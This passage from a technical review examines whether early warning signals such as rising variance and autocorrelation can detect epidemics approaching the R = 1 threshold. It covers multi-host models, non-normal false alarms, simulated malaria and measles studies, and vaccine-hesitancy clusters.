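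Below the threshold, at R values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the infected counts generally gave accurate estimates and the susceptible counts did not. Too few people are infected there to affect the number susceptible much, so births and deaths set the pace of its fluctuations. In the mixture formula, the informative eigenvalue has a weight near 1 for the infected counts and near 0 for the susceptible counts. Above the threshold, the two counts usually rise and fall together in cycles, and both gave similarly accurate estimates.

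The noise calculations also showed that, below the threshold, the number infected gave accurate estimates over a much wider range of noise than the number susceptible did. Much of the range in which the susceptible counts would have been accurate was impossible, because it required the disturbances in the two numbers to be more strongly correlated than is mathematically possible.

This result is convenient because health agencies are much more likely to have records of infections than of susceptibility. But they usually record new cases over a period rather than the number of people infected at one moment. When O'Dea and colleagues used simulated case reports, the estimates were about as accurate, but the data more often contained too little information to produce an estimate. Lower reporting rates also reduced the number of estimates without clearly making them less accurate.

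The timing of the observations also mattered. At R = 0.9, the autocorrelation fell by a factor of 2.7 about every 23 weeks, and the method gave no estimates when observations were more than about four weeks apart. O'Dea and colleagues advise keeping the time between observations much shorter than the recovery time, and the total observation period much longer. Observing for long enough becomes harder near the threshold. For the 22-day infections in their model, the single-population formula gives a recovery time of about six years at R = 0.99, so a 20-year record would cover only about three recovery times.

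The main tests also favoured the method in two ways. R stayed constant for all 20 years, and there was only one host type, so the only variables to choose between were the numbers of infected and susceptible people. O'Dea and colleagues doubted that their way of choosing a variable would be practical in systems with many variables, because several eigenvalues would probably influence each record. They wondered whether harmonic inversion, a technique for separating several decay rates and frequencies in one signal, could help.

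In the weakly connected pair, a single curve fitted for type 2 would mostly match the fast mode, with a recovery time of 1.4 weeks, and could miss the slow one, with a recovery time of 22 weeks. O'Dea called the method "still a long way from practical use" and said it needed testing on real data, according to *Scientists a step closer to predicting epidemics*, a University of Georgia press release about the study.

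### Collapse without warning

The signal can also be absent from the population that is about to collapse. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) simulated juvenile prey, adult prey and a predator that eats only the adults. They raised the predator's death rate in small steps until the predators suddenly died out. At each step, they ran the model for 60,000 time units and used the last 50,000 to calculate the autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

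They repeated the experiment with random changes to the death rates of different groups:

| Death rates disturbed | Clear warning in juveniles? | Clear warning in adults or predators? |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles only | Yes | No |
| Adults only | No | No |
| All three, independently | Yes | No |
| All three, identically | No | No |

When the disturbances struck only adults, or all three groups identically, every autocorrelation fell as the collapse approached. An observer expecting autocorrelation to rise would have concluded that the community was becoming more stable.

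The slow mode near the collapse consisted almost entirely of changes in juvenile numbers, so it barely showed in adult and predator numbers. Disturbing the juveniles triggered this mode, while disturbing the adults mainly triggered the other two modes, which oscillated and faded faster as the collapse approached.

Boerlijst and colleagues found the same lack of a warning signal when they applied other types of noise to the adults. In a more detailed model, in which consumers varied in body size, neither juvenile nor adult consumers showed a warning signal. They concluded that early warning signals are not universal, but left open how often collapses happen without them. They pointed out that people who monitor fish stocks often count only older fish, and so might miss a signal in the juveniles. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) calls the choice of which variable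 to monitor an under-explored area.

The result only partly carries over to epidemics. In the predator-prey model, an increase in one group can reduce another, whereas K has no negative entries. If infection can travel from every host type to every other, even indirectly, an extra infection in any type adds to the slow mode. Random infections therefore always disturb the slow mode at least slightly, and every host type takes part in it to some extent. An epidemic can still be silent in practice, as the type 2 counts were, because the contribution may be too small to detect.

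Researchers often cite an epidemic model from *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* (Kuehn, 2011) as another case where the obvious variable gives no warning. The model has 100,000 people joined by a million social links, and susceptible people can replace a link to an infected person with one to another susceptible person. Kuehn gradually raised the chance of infection across each link and averaged the variance over 1,000 runs. The variance in the number of links between susceptible people rose clearly near the threshold, while the number infected gave no useful warning. Kuehn concluded that measuring links could be much more important than measuring infections.

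This is weaker evidence against infected counts than it seems, because the simulation raised the chance of infection too quickly for the number infected to respond much. The chance went from zero to its threshold value in about four time steps, while infected people took 500 time steps on average to recover. Kuehn's equations imply that, at the threshold, the slow mode contains about 1.7 extra infected people for every link lost between susceptible people, so infected counts should also show the approach if it is slow enough.

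### Choosing which host to watch

If only some host types give a useful signal, it would help to know in advance which ones. Dakos (2018), in *Identifying best-indicator species for abrupt transitions in multispecies communities*, looked for a way to predict this in simulated communities of competing species. He increased the stress on each community until its composition changed abruptly, and compared trends in variance and autocorrelation across species. He also used the dominant eigenvector to work out how sensitive each species was to disturbances, since species that contribute more to the slow mode should slow down more.

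The strength of the signals varied greatly between species. Species that were about to collapse or invade had the strongest trends on average, and how many other species they interacted with made no difference. But Dakos explains in Science Trends' *Canaries in a coal mine* that some species changed greatly without showing a signal, because other species were driving the change. The collapsing predator in the model by Boerlijst and colleagues is a similar case.

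O'Dea and colleagues object that the noise can matter as much as the eigenvector. The results for the weakly connected pair support this. When type 1's own value is 0.95, the eigenvectors are the same in every row of the noise table, so a rule based on the eigenvector alone would give type 2 the same rating each time. But type 2's autocorrelation ranges from 0.50 to 0.99 across those rows.

The objection matters less if the aim is only to rank the host types. Type 1's autocorrelation rises steeply in the three rows of the table where disturbances reach it directly, so the eigenvector correctly indicates that type 1 is the host to watch in those cases. But the eigenvector doesn't show how strong the signal will be in the other host, which may be the only one with a usable record.

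Using the eigenvector also requires a model of the system, and early warning signals were meant to work without one. *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts* proposes estimating the slowest mode directly from natural fluctuations and responses to small disturbances. Dakos suggests comparing how quickly the signals change in the species already monitored. Both approaches need records from several species or places, so they offer little help to an agency that has counts from only one.

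## Why one host type can signal danger when no threshold is near

Counts from one host type can also become more variable and more strongly autocorrelated while R stays far below 1, producing a false alarm. This can happen when infection passes easily from one host type to another but rarely comes back.

### Growth before decay

Suppose that type 1 hosts are animals that catch an infection from their environment, and type 2 hosts are people who catch it from the animals. Infections last one week on average in both. Each animal infection causes c = 5 human infections, but animals do not infect each other and people infect nobody, which makes them dead-end hosts. Extra infections in animals, x₁, and in people, x₂, then follow:

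dx₁/dt = −x₁

dx₂/dt = c·x₁ − x₂

Both eigenvalues of K are 0, so R = 0. Both eigenvalues of J are −1 per week, whatever the value of c. By these measures, the system is as far below the epidemic threshold as it can be.

If 100 extra animals become infected, then after t weeks there are 100e^(−t) extra infections in animals and 500t·e^(−t) in people. The number in people rises from zero to 184 after one week. The combined total peaks at about 225, falls to 18 by week five and is below one by week ten.

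Mathematicians call a system like this non-normal. J is normal if JJᵀ = JᵀJ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The eigenvectors of a normal J are at right angles, so the parts of a disturbance along them cannot cancel. In a non-normal system, two large parts can nearly cancel at first. As one fades faster than the other, they stop cancelling and the disturbance grows, even though each part is shrinking. One-way infection between hosts with equal removal rates is the extreme case, because the two eigenvectors coincide. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026), in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, call this the theoretical maximum of non-normal sensitivity.

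Reactivity is the fastest rate at which a small disturbance can grow at first in a system that will eventually recover. *Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases* credits the measure to Neubert and Caswell, who showed that it equals the largest eigenvalue of:

H = (J + Jᵀ)/2

In the example, H has −1 in both diagonal entries and 2.5 in the other two, so its eigenvalues are −3.5 and 1.5, and reactivity is 1.5 per week. Growth is fastest when it starts from equal excesses in the two types. With 50 extra infections in each, the excess falls at a rate of 50 per week in animals and rises at a rate of 200 per week in people.

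If equal, independent noise keeps striking both types, the variance in people is 1 + c²/2 times its value without any infection from animals. The autocorrelation between two human counts δ weeks apart is:

autocorrelation = e^(−δ)·[1 + δc²/(2 + c²)]

| Human infections per animal infection, c | R | Variance in people, relative to c = 0 | Autocorrelation in people, one week apart | Reactivity (per week) |
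|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.49 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 13.5 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 51 | 0.73 | 4 |

If people came into closer contact with animals over several years, c might rise from 0 to 5. Both signals would then climb in the human counts, while the animal counts would show no change. An analyst who had only the human counts and treated people as a single population with week-long infections would conclude from the autocorrelation that R had risen from 0 to 0.66.

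The false signal does not depend on assuming equal noise. With chance infections and recoveries and one import per week into each type, variance in people would rise 18.5-fold and their autocorrelation would reach 0.62. However, c has to change during the record to produce a trend. If c had always been 5, the human counts would be highly variable throughout, but there would be no reason to expect a high Kendall's τ.

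### Reactivity as a warning signal

Growth of this kind can also be evidence that a threshold is near. *Transient indicators of tipping points in infectious diseases* (O'Regan, O'Dea and colleagues, 2020) examined reactivity and maximum amplification, which is the largest multiple of its original size that a disturbance can reach. Both changed systematically as the epidemic models approached the threshold. According to a University of Georgia summary, the models represented measles and pertussis (whooping cough), and disturbances typically grew faster and larger near the threshold.

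The team then designed indicators to detect these trends in case reports. In simulated records, the indicators reliably distinguished between levels of vaccine uptake. They are appealing because short-term growth may be easier to observe than a full recovery.

A simplified model of one population shows what these measures add. Suppose that infections last a week, few people are infected and births are too slow to matter. Extra infections, x, then change the number of susceptible people, s, but a small change in s has almost no effect on x:

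ds/dt = −R·x

dx/dt = −(1−R)·x

This is one-way coupling again, so the model is non-normal even with a single host type.

| R | Recovery time of infections (weeks) | Reactivity (per week) | Maximum amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.49 | 99 |

The shortfall in susceptible people grows here because every new infection uses one up. Near the threshold, maximum amplification is close to R/(1−R), the average number of further cases in a chain started by one infection, so it provides much the same information as the recovery time. Reactivity rises at an increasing rate as R increases, but it reaches only 0.5 at the threshold, where the recovery time and maximum amplification become infinite. A rise in reactivity could therefore show that R is increasing, but without a model of the disease it would not show how close the threshold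 is.

Reactivity is also hard to compare between diseases. The spillover example has three times the reactivity that this model has at its threshold, yet its R is 0. Reactivity also depends on the choice of units, because the size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations in each variable. If we count human infections in tens, c becomes 0.5 and reactivity falls from 1.5 to −0.75, although the hosts behave as before and the eigenvalues of J do not change.

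Some researchers therefore choose which hosts or variables should count towards the size of a disturbance. *Epidemicity of cholera spread and the fate of infection control measures* takes this approach. It studies short-term growth mainly because flare-ups below the threshold can still kill people, fill hospitals and merge with other local outbreaks, not because such growth helps predict a threshold. Li and Zou (2024), in *R0 May Not Tell Us Everything*, likewise use reactivity to examine how travel between places affects the short-term course of a disease. The 184 extra human infections in the spillover example would be a problem for a hospital planning next month's beds, even though they could never start a self-sustaining epidemic.

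### False alarms with the eigenvalues fixed

Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, make the general case that such growth can be mistaken for an approaching threshold. The paper appeared in 2026 under the title *Pseudo-bifurcations in stochastic non-normal systems*. Its central model has two variables, n and r, with equal noise in each:

dn/dt = −αn + r/κ

dr/dt = κn − αr

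When κ is large, n affects r strongly and r barely affects n. The eigenvalues are −α + 1 and −α − 1 for every κ, so changing κ makes the system more or less lopsided without moving it towards the threshold. The system is normal at κ = 1.

For large κ, the variance of r grows in proportion to κ². If α = 2, for example, the dominant eigenvalue is −1, and raising κ from 1 to 10 increases the variance about 13-fold. The correlation time, which Troude and colleagues calculate from how steeply the autocorrelation first falls, increases by the same factor.

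By their formula, disturbances to r start to grow when κ > α + √(α² − 1), which is also the condition for positive reactivity. The right-hand side is 3.7 at α = 2 but falls to 1 as the dominant eigenvalue approaches zero, so almost any lopsidedness then produces growth. This fits O'Regan and colleagues' finding that reactivity changes near the threshold. They see it as an extra warning signal, while Troude and colleagues warn that the growth can make a system look closer to the threshold than it is.

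In a simulation with ten variables, Troude and colleagues fixed the eigenvalues between −10 and −1 and set κ to 30. The average of the variables showed repeated bursts, during which its estimated recovery rate approached zero and its variance rose, as they would near a threshold. In another simulation, a system with rising κ produced almost the same trends as four standard models approaching real tipping points, but the team had chosen the rise in κ to make the theoretical variances match. The comparison shows that a false alarm can look like a real one, but not that this happens often.

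They argue that it probably happens often, because almost all matrices are non-normal. This argument is weak on its own, since a matrix can be only slightly non-normal. Their model also keeps the eigenvalues fixed as the system becomes lopsided, because the effect of r on n shrinks by the same factor as the effect of n on r grows. There is no general reason for epidemics to behave this way. Suppose each human infection in the spillover example caused 0.04 animal infections. R would be √(5 × 0.04), or about 0.45, and raising c from 5 to 25 would bring it to 1. The rising signals in people would then be a genuine warning. They are a false alarm only if people don't infect animals, or infect so few that R stays low.

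The real data in the paper come from epilepsy, not epidemics. Troude and colleagues analysed 23-channel brain recordings from one patient at Children's Hospital Boston. Their estimate of κ rose as one seizure began and stayed high after it ended. Averaged over six of the patient's seizures, κ was higher during the seizure than before. They suggest that early warning signals of seizures may come from this rise in κ rather than from a nearby threshold. However, a rise in κ does not rule out a change in the dominant eigenvalue at the same time, and one patient is little evidence for a general claim.

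Looker and colleagues apply similar ideas to a population going through an epidemic wave, rather than one near its resting level. J changes throughout the wave because the numbers of susceptible and infected hosts keep changing. They show that random events always add variance, but that J can add to the total variance only while reactivity is positive.

In Looker and colleagues' main example, one infection would cause four others if everybody were susceptible. Only 40% are susceptible at the start, so R begins at about 1.6, then falls through 1 at the peak of the wave. The variance of the number infected peaks twice. The first peak comes largely from ordinary growth, as standard theory predicts. The second, smaller peak comes after the eigenvalues of J have turned negative, when one would expect disturbances to fade. They attribute this second peak to the rotation of J's eigenvectors as the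 epidemic progresses.

Simulations broadly agreed with this prediction in populations of 10,000 and 100,000. In a population of 1,000, the second peak disappeared because some outbreaks took off late, which spread the variance out over time. The team also simulated a disease with R below 1 throughout. Every run started from the same state, so the variance between runs began at zero. It then rose at first, entirely because of random infections and recoveries.

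The paper uses no outbreak data. It calculates variances across thousands of simulated epidemics at the same moment, whereas a health agency sees each epidemic only once. Looker and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over time is not a valid substitute when conditions keep changing, although records of similar outbreaks might help.

They also suggest that their theory helps explain mixed results from COVID-19. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, found that the usual indicators mostly fell before the second wave in Europe, which they explained by the first wave's effects not yet having died away. Transient behaviour can therefore hide a warning as well as create a false one.

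### Telling amplification from slow recovery

The rate at which disturbances eventually fade distinguishes the cases, because it approaches zero near a threshold but does not change in the spillover example. Variance and short-interval autocorrelation are poor substitutes for this rate. The table compares human counts in the spillover example with counts from two single populations, one with the same one-week autocorrelation and another that has the same variance if the noise is equally strong.

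| Time between counts | Spillover, R = 0 | Single population, R = 0.66 | Single population, R = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 week | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 3 weeks | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 5 weeks | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

At an interval of one day, the spillover counts look almost as slow as those from a population at R = 0.93. Calculating the correlation time from this first part of each curve, as Troude and colleagues do, gives 13.5 weeks in both cases. At an interval of three weeks, the curves are far apart. The spillover curve starts flat because infections in animals keep supplying new human cases, but then it falls nearly as fast as the infections end. The spillover curve's value at one week never exceeds 0.74, however large c becomes.

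Spillover is harder to distinguish from the population at R = 0.66. At a lag of three weeks, their autocorrelations differ by 0.17, and the standard error is about 0.14 with 100 weekly counts. The standard error falls to about 0.04 with 20 years of counts, but only if c and R stay constant for that long. Distinguishing the two also requires knowing how long infections last, because if infections in animals lasted ten weeks, human cases would fade over ten weeks too, with no threshold nearby.

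Counts from both host types make the test much stronger. In the spillover example, the autocorrelation in animals stays at 0.37, and changes in animal infections precede those in people by about half a week. If the records are good enough to estimate J, researchers can track its dominant eigenvalue and reactivity separately. A dominant eigenvalue that moves towards zero suggests an approaching threshold, provided that J covers only infected hosts. If reactivity rises while the eigenvalue stays the same, outbreaks may become larger but will still die out.

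Shared disturbances can make even this comparison misleading. *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points* (2024) shows that when one source of noise affects several parts of a system, some measurements can falsely show slowing or fail to show it when it is real, even if the parts do not affect each other. Weather could be a shared source of noise for an infection in animals and people, so an analysis that assumes independent noise in each host type could give the wrong result.

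When only human counts are available, a quick eventual decay is good evidence that human cases are not close to sustaining an epidemic on their own. It is much weaker evidence about the animals, because a slow mode among them may barely show in human counts.

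## Tests on simulated epidemics with many host groups

The examples so far have one or two host types and mostly fixed conditions. Real populations contain many groups, and R changes while health agencies are counting cases. Researchers have used simulations to test whether early warning signals still work in these conditions.

Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, explain that simulations are useful because researchers can calculate or estimate R at any time and repeat the same epidemic hundreds of times. In a real record, nobody knows exactly when R reached 1, so a signal that rises before an outbreak might be rising for reasons unrelated to critical slowing down.

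Simulations cannot show how closely real diseases resemble the model, or how often case counts change for reasons the model leaves out, such as a new diagnostic test.

### Malaria control, measured in humans only

The human-mosquito model used earlier to calculate recovery times comes from a simulation study by O'Regan and colleagues. In their simulations, control measures gradually reduce R from 225 per cycle, when about 99% of the 1,000 humans are infected, to the threshold of 1. A malaria programme could use a warning signal to recognise that elimination is near. Recovery also slows when R approaches the threshold from above, because the pull back towards the usual number infected weakens.

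The team simulated four control measures, each of which changed one part of the model at a steady rate:

| Control measure | Starting value | Value at the threshold | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets reduce biting | 0.3 bites per mosquito per day | 0.02 | 8 |
| Fewer mosquitoes | 10,000 | 44 | 27 |
| Drugs shorten human infections | 100 days | 11 hours | 6 |
| Insecticide shortens mosquito lives | 10 days | 1 hour | 25 |

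They simulated each control measure 500 times and compared the results with runs in which nothing changed. Although the model also tracked infected mosquitoes, they analysed only the weekly number of infected humans. They removed the slow trend from each record, calculated the signals in a moving window half as long as the record, and measured each signal's trend with Kendall's τ.

Variance and the coefficient of variation performed well under all four control measures. Autocorrelation performed well when control reduced biting or mosquito numbers, but poorly when it shortened human infections or mosquito lives.

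O'Regan and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues may explain this difference, though they say the hypothesis needs more research. When control reduced transmission, both eigenvalues moved towards zero. When control shortened infections, the second eigenvalue could move away from zero, so one part of each disturbance faded faster while the other faded more slowly.

The equations also suggest a more specific explanation for the drug treatment runs: treatment makes humans a worse host type to watch because it shortens their infections. When R has fallen to 1.125, human infections last only half a day, while mosquito infections still last ten days. The slow recovery time is 88 days, but the slow mode supplies only about half of the variance in human counts, so the one-week autocorrelation of those counts is about 0.47. Under bed nets at the same R, human infections still last 100 days, and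 the autocorrelation is about 0.99.

In the runs with shorter mosquito lives, the same calculation gives an autocorrelation near zero at the start and about 0.9 before the halfway point. The first moving window covers the first half of the record, so most of the rise is over when the trend measurement begins.

Variance scored well, but whether it rose or fell depended on the control measure. It rose for most of the approach to the threshold under bed nets and mosquito reduction, and fell as human infections or mosquito lives became shorter. A malaria programme would need to know which direction to expect, which is harder if it uses several control measures at once.

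To test the effect of incomplete reporting, the team randomly kept between 20% and 90% of the infections in each record. The coefficient of variation was the most robust signal, while variance and autocorrelation were generally more sensitive to missing cases.

These tests were easy in one respect, because almost everyone stayed infected in the comparison runs and the fall in cases alone would have distinguished the two sets of runs. That fall also directly raises the coefficient of variation, because the mean is its denominator. A programme that has already cut cases sharply has the harder task of telling whether R is now 2 or 1.1.

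The threshold values are also extreme. No insecticide programme will reduce the average mosquito's life to an hour, and a mosquito that lived so briefly could not pass malaria on, because the parasite needs time to develop inside it. O'Regan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this delay. They also note that real malaria records may include only people sick enough to seek treatment.

### Measles returning in five models

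Brett, Ajelli and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, asked whether slowing down also occurs in much more detailed models. They simulated a measles-like disease that returns as fewer newborns are vaccinated. They used five models, which differ mainly in who meets whom:

| Model | Contacts between people | Estimated years until R = 1 |
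|---|---|---|
| Simple | Everyone mixes equally | 15.6 |
| Seasonal | Everyone mixes equally, but more transmission in term time | 14.2 |
| Age-structured | 75 age groups, with contact rates from a British survey | 12.3 |
| Mplex | A network of households, schools and community contacts based on Italian data | 13.6 |
| FRED | Individually simulated residents of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with homes, schools and workplaces | 9.6 |

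Each population had about a million people. One infection would cause about ten others if everybody were susceptible, so the disease could sustain itself once vaccine coverage fell below about 90%. Infections lasted 13 days on average, including 8 days before the person became infectious. Infections kept arriving from outside, and the researchers assumed every case was reported.

Vaccine uptake among newborns fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years. One passage in the paper gives the starting level as 95%, but the methods, the abstract and a figure caption give 92%. The team ran each model 100 times.

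Vaccine uptake dropped below 90% in less than 18 months, but R took about a decade or more to reach 1. Unvaccinated people accumulated slowly because the decline affected only newborns, who make up 1.3% of the population each year in most of the models.

Only the simple model has a formula for the moment when R reaches 1. For the others, the team estimated that moment by fitting a basic transmission model to all 100 runs. They checked this method on the simple model, where it gave 15.6 years, close to the true value of 15.3. The estimates for the more detailed models are less certain because the fitted model does not include their age groups or networks.

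#### Slowing down in all five

Autocorrelation between monthly counts rose before the threshold in all five models. This is good evidence that critical slowing down does not depend on the unrealistic assumption that everyone mixes equally. Brett and colleagues expected this result because, in each model, long chains of infection become more likely as more people become susceptible.

Autocorrelation did not reach 1 at the threshold in any of the five models, because infections reduced the number of susceptible people and R changed too quickly for the counts to adjust. In the simple model, R was about 0.97 a year before the threshold, when the recovery time was already about 17 months. FRED approached the threshold fastest and had a lower autocorrelation there.

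#### How well the signals performed

To score each signal, the team compared its value in one run with its values during the five years before uptake began to fall. The AUC here is therefore the chance that a signal was higher after the decline began than before it. Unlike the AUCs in the malaria study, it does not use Kendall's τ. These are the results one year before the estimated threshold:

| Signal | AUC across the five models |
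|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.75–0.83 |
| Autocorrelation and index of dispersion | 0.67–0.81 |
| Coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis | Above 0.5 in some models and below it in others |

The index of dispersion is the variance divided by the mean. Skewness measures how lopsided the counts are, and kurtosis measures how much extreme values contribute to their spread.

A health agency that relied on one signal with an AUC of 0.8 would get many false alarms or miss many outbreaks. The team gave recent counts more weight, but half the total weight still went to counts more than about three years old, from when R was lower. Reducing the weight of old counts faster might have raised the scores.

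The mean and the variance scored best, and autocorrelation did slightly worse. All the comparison data came from stable conditions, so the scores do not reflect how sensitive the mean and variance are to imported cases. These results suggest that average case numbers can be at least as useful to a health agency as a more complicated signal, provided that imported cases and reporting are stable.

The direction of the three inconsistent signals depended on the model. The coefficient of variation and kurtosis had AUCs above 0.5 only in FRED, while skewness had them in both FRED and the age-structured model. A consistent fall would still have been useful, but a health agency that did not know which model best described its population would not know whether to look for a rise or a fall.

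The single-population formulas explain why the coefficient of variation is a poor guide. The mean number infected is mD/(1−R) and the standard deviation is √(mD)/(1−R), so dividing one by the other cancels R:

coefficient of variation = 1/√(mD)

The same signal was the most robust in the malaria simulations, where R approached 1 from above and the mean fell towards zero. A signal that works for a disease nearing elimination may therefore not work for one that is returning.

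### Models fitted to four cities

Tredennick and colleagues fitted measles models to weekly case reports from four cities in Niger between 1995 and 2005, then used the fitted models to simulate new epidemics. The cities' average populations ranged from about 150,000 to 750,000. The team simulated each city separately, so infection did not pass between them.

Each re-emergence simulation started with far fewer susceptible people than the fitted model had, as if a large outbreak had just ended. Births then gradually added susceptible people until R reached 1. The test compared the first half of this period with the second half across 500 runs for each city and starting level.

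The mean, variance, autocorrelation and index of dispersion performed about equally well, often with AUCs near 1. They did worse when the simulation started with more susceptible people, because R then reached 1 sooner, which left less data for each calculation.

The signals would be of limited use in practice. Even the mildest case tested started with only half the fitted number of susceptible people, and the signals in that case were already weak for most cities. In further simulations, outbreaks reduced the number of susceptible people below that level every time in Niamey, the capital, but only 26% of the time in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez.

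Elimination was harder to detect. When the team gradually raised vaccination from 70%, only the mean, variance and autocovariance (autocorrelation multiplied by the variance) were reliable signals, and all three fell. Autocorrelation was a weak signal, as it was under two of the malaria control measures. The coefficient of variation was also unreliable, so its success in the malaria model does not extend to elimination in general. Signals of elimination performed worse in the smaller cities, probably because chance affects their case numbers more.

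### What total cases can hide

The five-model study simulated many host groups but analysed only the total number of cases. It shows that slowing down can appear in the total for a complex population, but it did not test whether slowing down appears in the counts from any one school, age group or neighbourhood.

A rise in transmission in one place can also be hard to detect in total case counts. Suppose a country has 100 separate towns, each with one imported case per week, and infections last one week. R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one town and stays at 0.5 in the others. That town's variance rises 25-fold, and its one-week autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The national variance rises by only 24%, and the autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.67.

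Brett and colleagues gave every newborn the same chance of being vaccinated in all five of their models, wherever the child lived and whoever its parents were, so they did not test the effect of clusters of unvaccinated people. They acknowledge that unvaccinated people in real populations tend to know each other, that such clusters have contributed to recent measles outbreaks, and that there is a pressing need to study critical slowing down in these conditions.

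### When unvaccinated people cluster

Clustering can raise R without changing average vaccine coverage. Suppose an infected person would infect ten others if everybody were susceptible. In the main group, which contains 95% of the population, 5% of people are susceptible. In the community that makes up the other 5% of the population, 25% are susceptible. Overall, 94% of people are immune, so R would be 0.6 if susceptible people were spread evenly.

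Now let people have a certain share of their contacts only within their own group, and the rest with the whole population at random. The next-generation matrix gives these values of R:

| Share of contacts kept within the group | R |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.91 |
| 40% | 1.11 |

With 40% of contacts kept within the group, the disease can sustain itself even though overall immunity is well above the usual 90% threshold. This requires both lower vaccination in the group and more contact among its members than would occur by chance.

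A small change in national coverage can therefore hide a large change in R. If 30% of contacts stay within the group and the community starts with the same 5% susceptible as everyone else, R is 0.5. R reaches 1 when 28% of the community is susceptible, by which point overall immunity has fallen only from 95% to 93.9%.

Case counts might reveal this danger when coverage figures do not. In the same example, with week-long infections and cases imported into each group in proportion to its number of susceptible people, the autocorrelation of total cases rises from 0.61 to 0.92 as R increases from 0.5 to 0.91. The rise is visible in the total because the community accounts for nearly half of all infections when R reaches 0.91. If the community were much smaller, or if it were one of many and the only one approaching its threshold, the signal in the total would be weaker, as in the example of the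 100 towns. A very small community would also run out of susceptible people too soon for long chains of infection to form.

There is good evidence that vaccination is uneven in this way. Moon, Marathe and Vullikanti (2023), in *Are all underimmunized measles clusters equally critical?*, used school immunisation records and a model of people's contacts to study measles in Virginia. Statewide coverage is high, but they found three clusters of postal areas with significantly lower immunisation. In their simulations, outbreaks varied greatly with the size, location and immunisation of the cluster that caused them.

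Clusters can also form because people influence each other. *Complex social contagion makes networks more vulnerable to disease outbreaks* (2012) models how negative opinions about vaccines spread when people need reinforcement from several contacts before changing their minds. The disease then spreads only among people who remain susceptible, and their network can have a different shape from the full social network.

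These studies concern outbreaks rather than early warning signals. A theoretical study more relevant to the signals, *Heterogeneous Population Dynamics and Scaling Laws near Epidemic Outbreaks* (2014), found that a population with different types of people still has an epidemic threshold, but that how variance rises as the population approaches it depends on factors missing from models with a single type. Rising variance may still be a warning, but a formula for a uniform population could give the wrong distance to the threshold.

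### Warning signals in vaccine opinions

In *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, Phillips, Anand and Bauch (2020) looked for warnings in opinions about vaccines instead of case counts. They simulated 40,000 people, each connected to about 30 others, with infection and opinions spreading through the same network. Each week, people compared their opinion with that of one random contact and could switch if they disagreed. Their choice depended on how risky they thought the vaccine was, how many of their contacts were infected and how strong the social pressure was to agree with their contacts.

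Phillips and colleagues tested spatial signals, which compare many people or places at one moment rather than following one count over time. Masuda explains that calculating these signals requires only one snapshot for each set of conditions. The simplest signal in the Phillips study counts the links between people who disagree about vaccination. Another, mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about a second.

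The researchers increased the perceived risk of the vaccine in small steps and let the simulated population settle after each one. They then looked for the point where each signal changed. In their model, the balance of opinion always turned against vaccination before vaccine protection declined, because people could change their minds but could not become unvaccinated. Opinions could therefore give a warning while most people were still immune.

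The warnings came later when social pressure was stronger. Mutual information gave the earliest warning of the spatial signals at 45% of the levels of social pressure tested. Mutual information and the count of disagreeing links both failed completely over part of the range where pressure was strong.

Phillips and colleagues concluded that spatial signals gave more warning than simple trends in a clear majority of cases. Their results do not support this very well, and tracking the average opinion on vaccination would often have been enough. They compared the earliest warning from any spatial signal with the earliest from any simple measure, such as the share of people in favour of vaccination. The spatial signal was earlier at only 14% of the levels of social pressure, and the two were equal at 64%. When they compared the latest warning of each kind, spatial signals did better at 45% of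 levels and worse at 36%.

The number of people infected was a poor warning signal. The researchers attribute this to the short duration of infection, which kept the number of people infected at any one time low. This is weak evidence against using case counts to detect an approach to R = 1, because their study defined its thresholds differently. The social threshold was where equal numbers of people supported and opposed vaccination, and the epidemiological threshold was where infection had made as many people immune as vaccination had.

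The model also does not represent established communities with low vaccination. Its network was random, so clusters could form only through people copying their contacts. *Effect of homophily on coupled behavior-disease dynamics near a tipping point*, by He and Bauch, comes closer by modelling two social groups. They found that a lack of contact between the groups could lead to early outbreaks, and that online discussion of vaccination could signal a coming fall in uptake.

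A health agency would rarely know everyone's opinions and social contacts. The thesis *Viewing Trends in Graph Connectivity as Early Warnings of Epidemics* therefore tested the warning signals using only part of the network. The signals were still useful but less effective, and how much less depended on the share of people sampled.

More recent work has not settled whether clusters give a reliable warning. *Phase Boundaries and Critical Transitions in Coupled Epidemic–Behavioral Systems* describes patterns of clustering in another simulated population but leaves their use as early warnings to future research. None of these studies tests whether case counts slow down as R approaches 1 in a population where unvaccinated people already live and mix together, the situation Brett and colleagues left out.

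## Combining counts from many hosts or places

A national total can hide slowing down in one town, and the counts from a single host type can miss it or give a false alarm. Many health agencies have separate records for each district, age group or species, and researchers have developed several ways to combine them. The methods differ in how much data they need and in whether they can distinguish a real approach to the threshold from a false alarm.

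### Four ways to combine records

The covariance of two records is the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix, C, lists this value for every pair of records, with each record's variance on the diagonal. To use it as a warning signal, an analyst would:

1. take a window of, say, 100 weeks and subtract each record's mean or slow trend
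2. calculate C from what remains
3. find the largest eigenvalue of C
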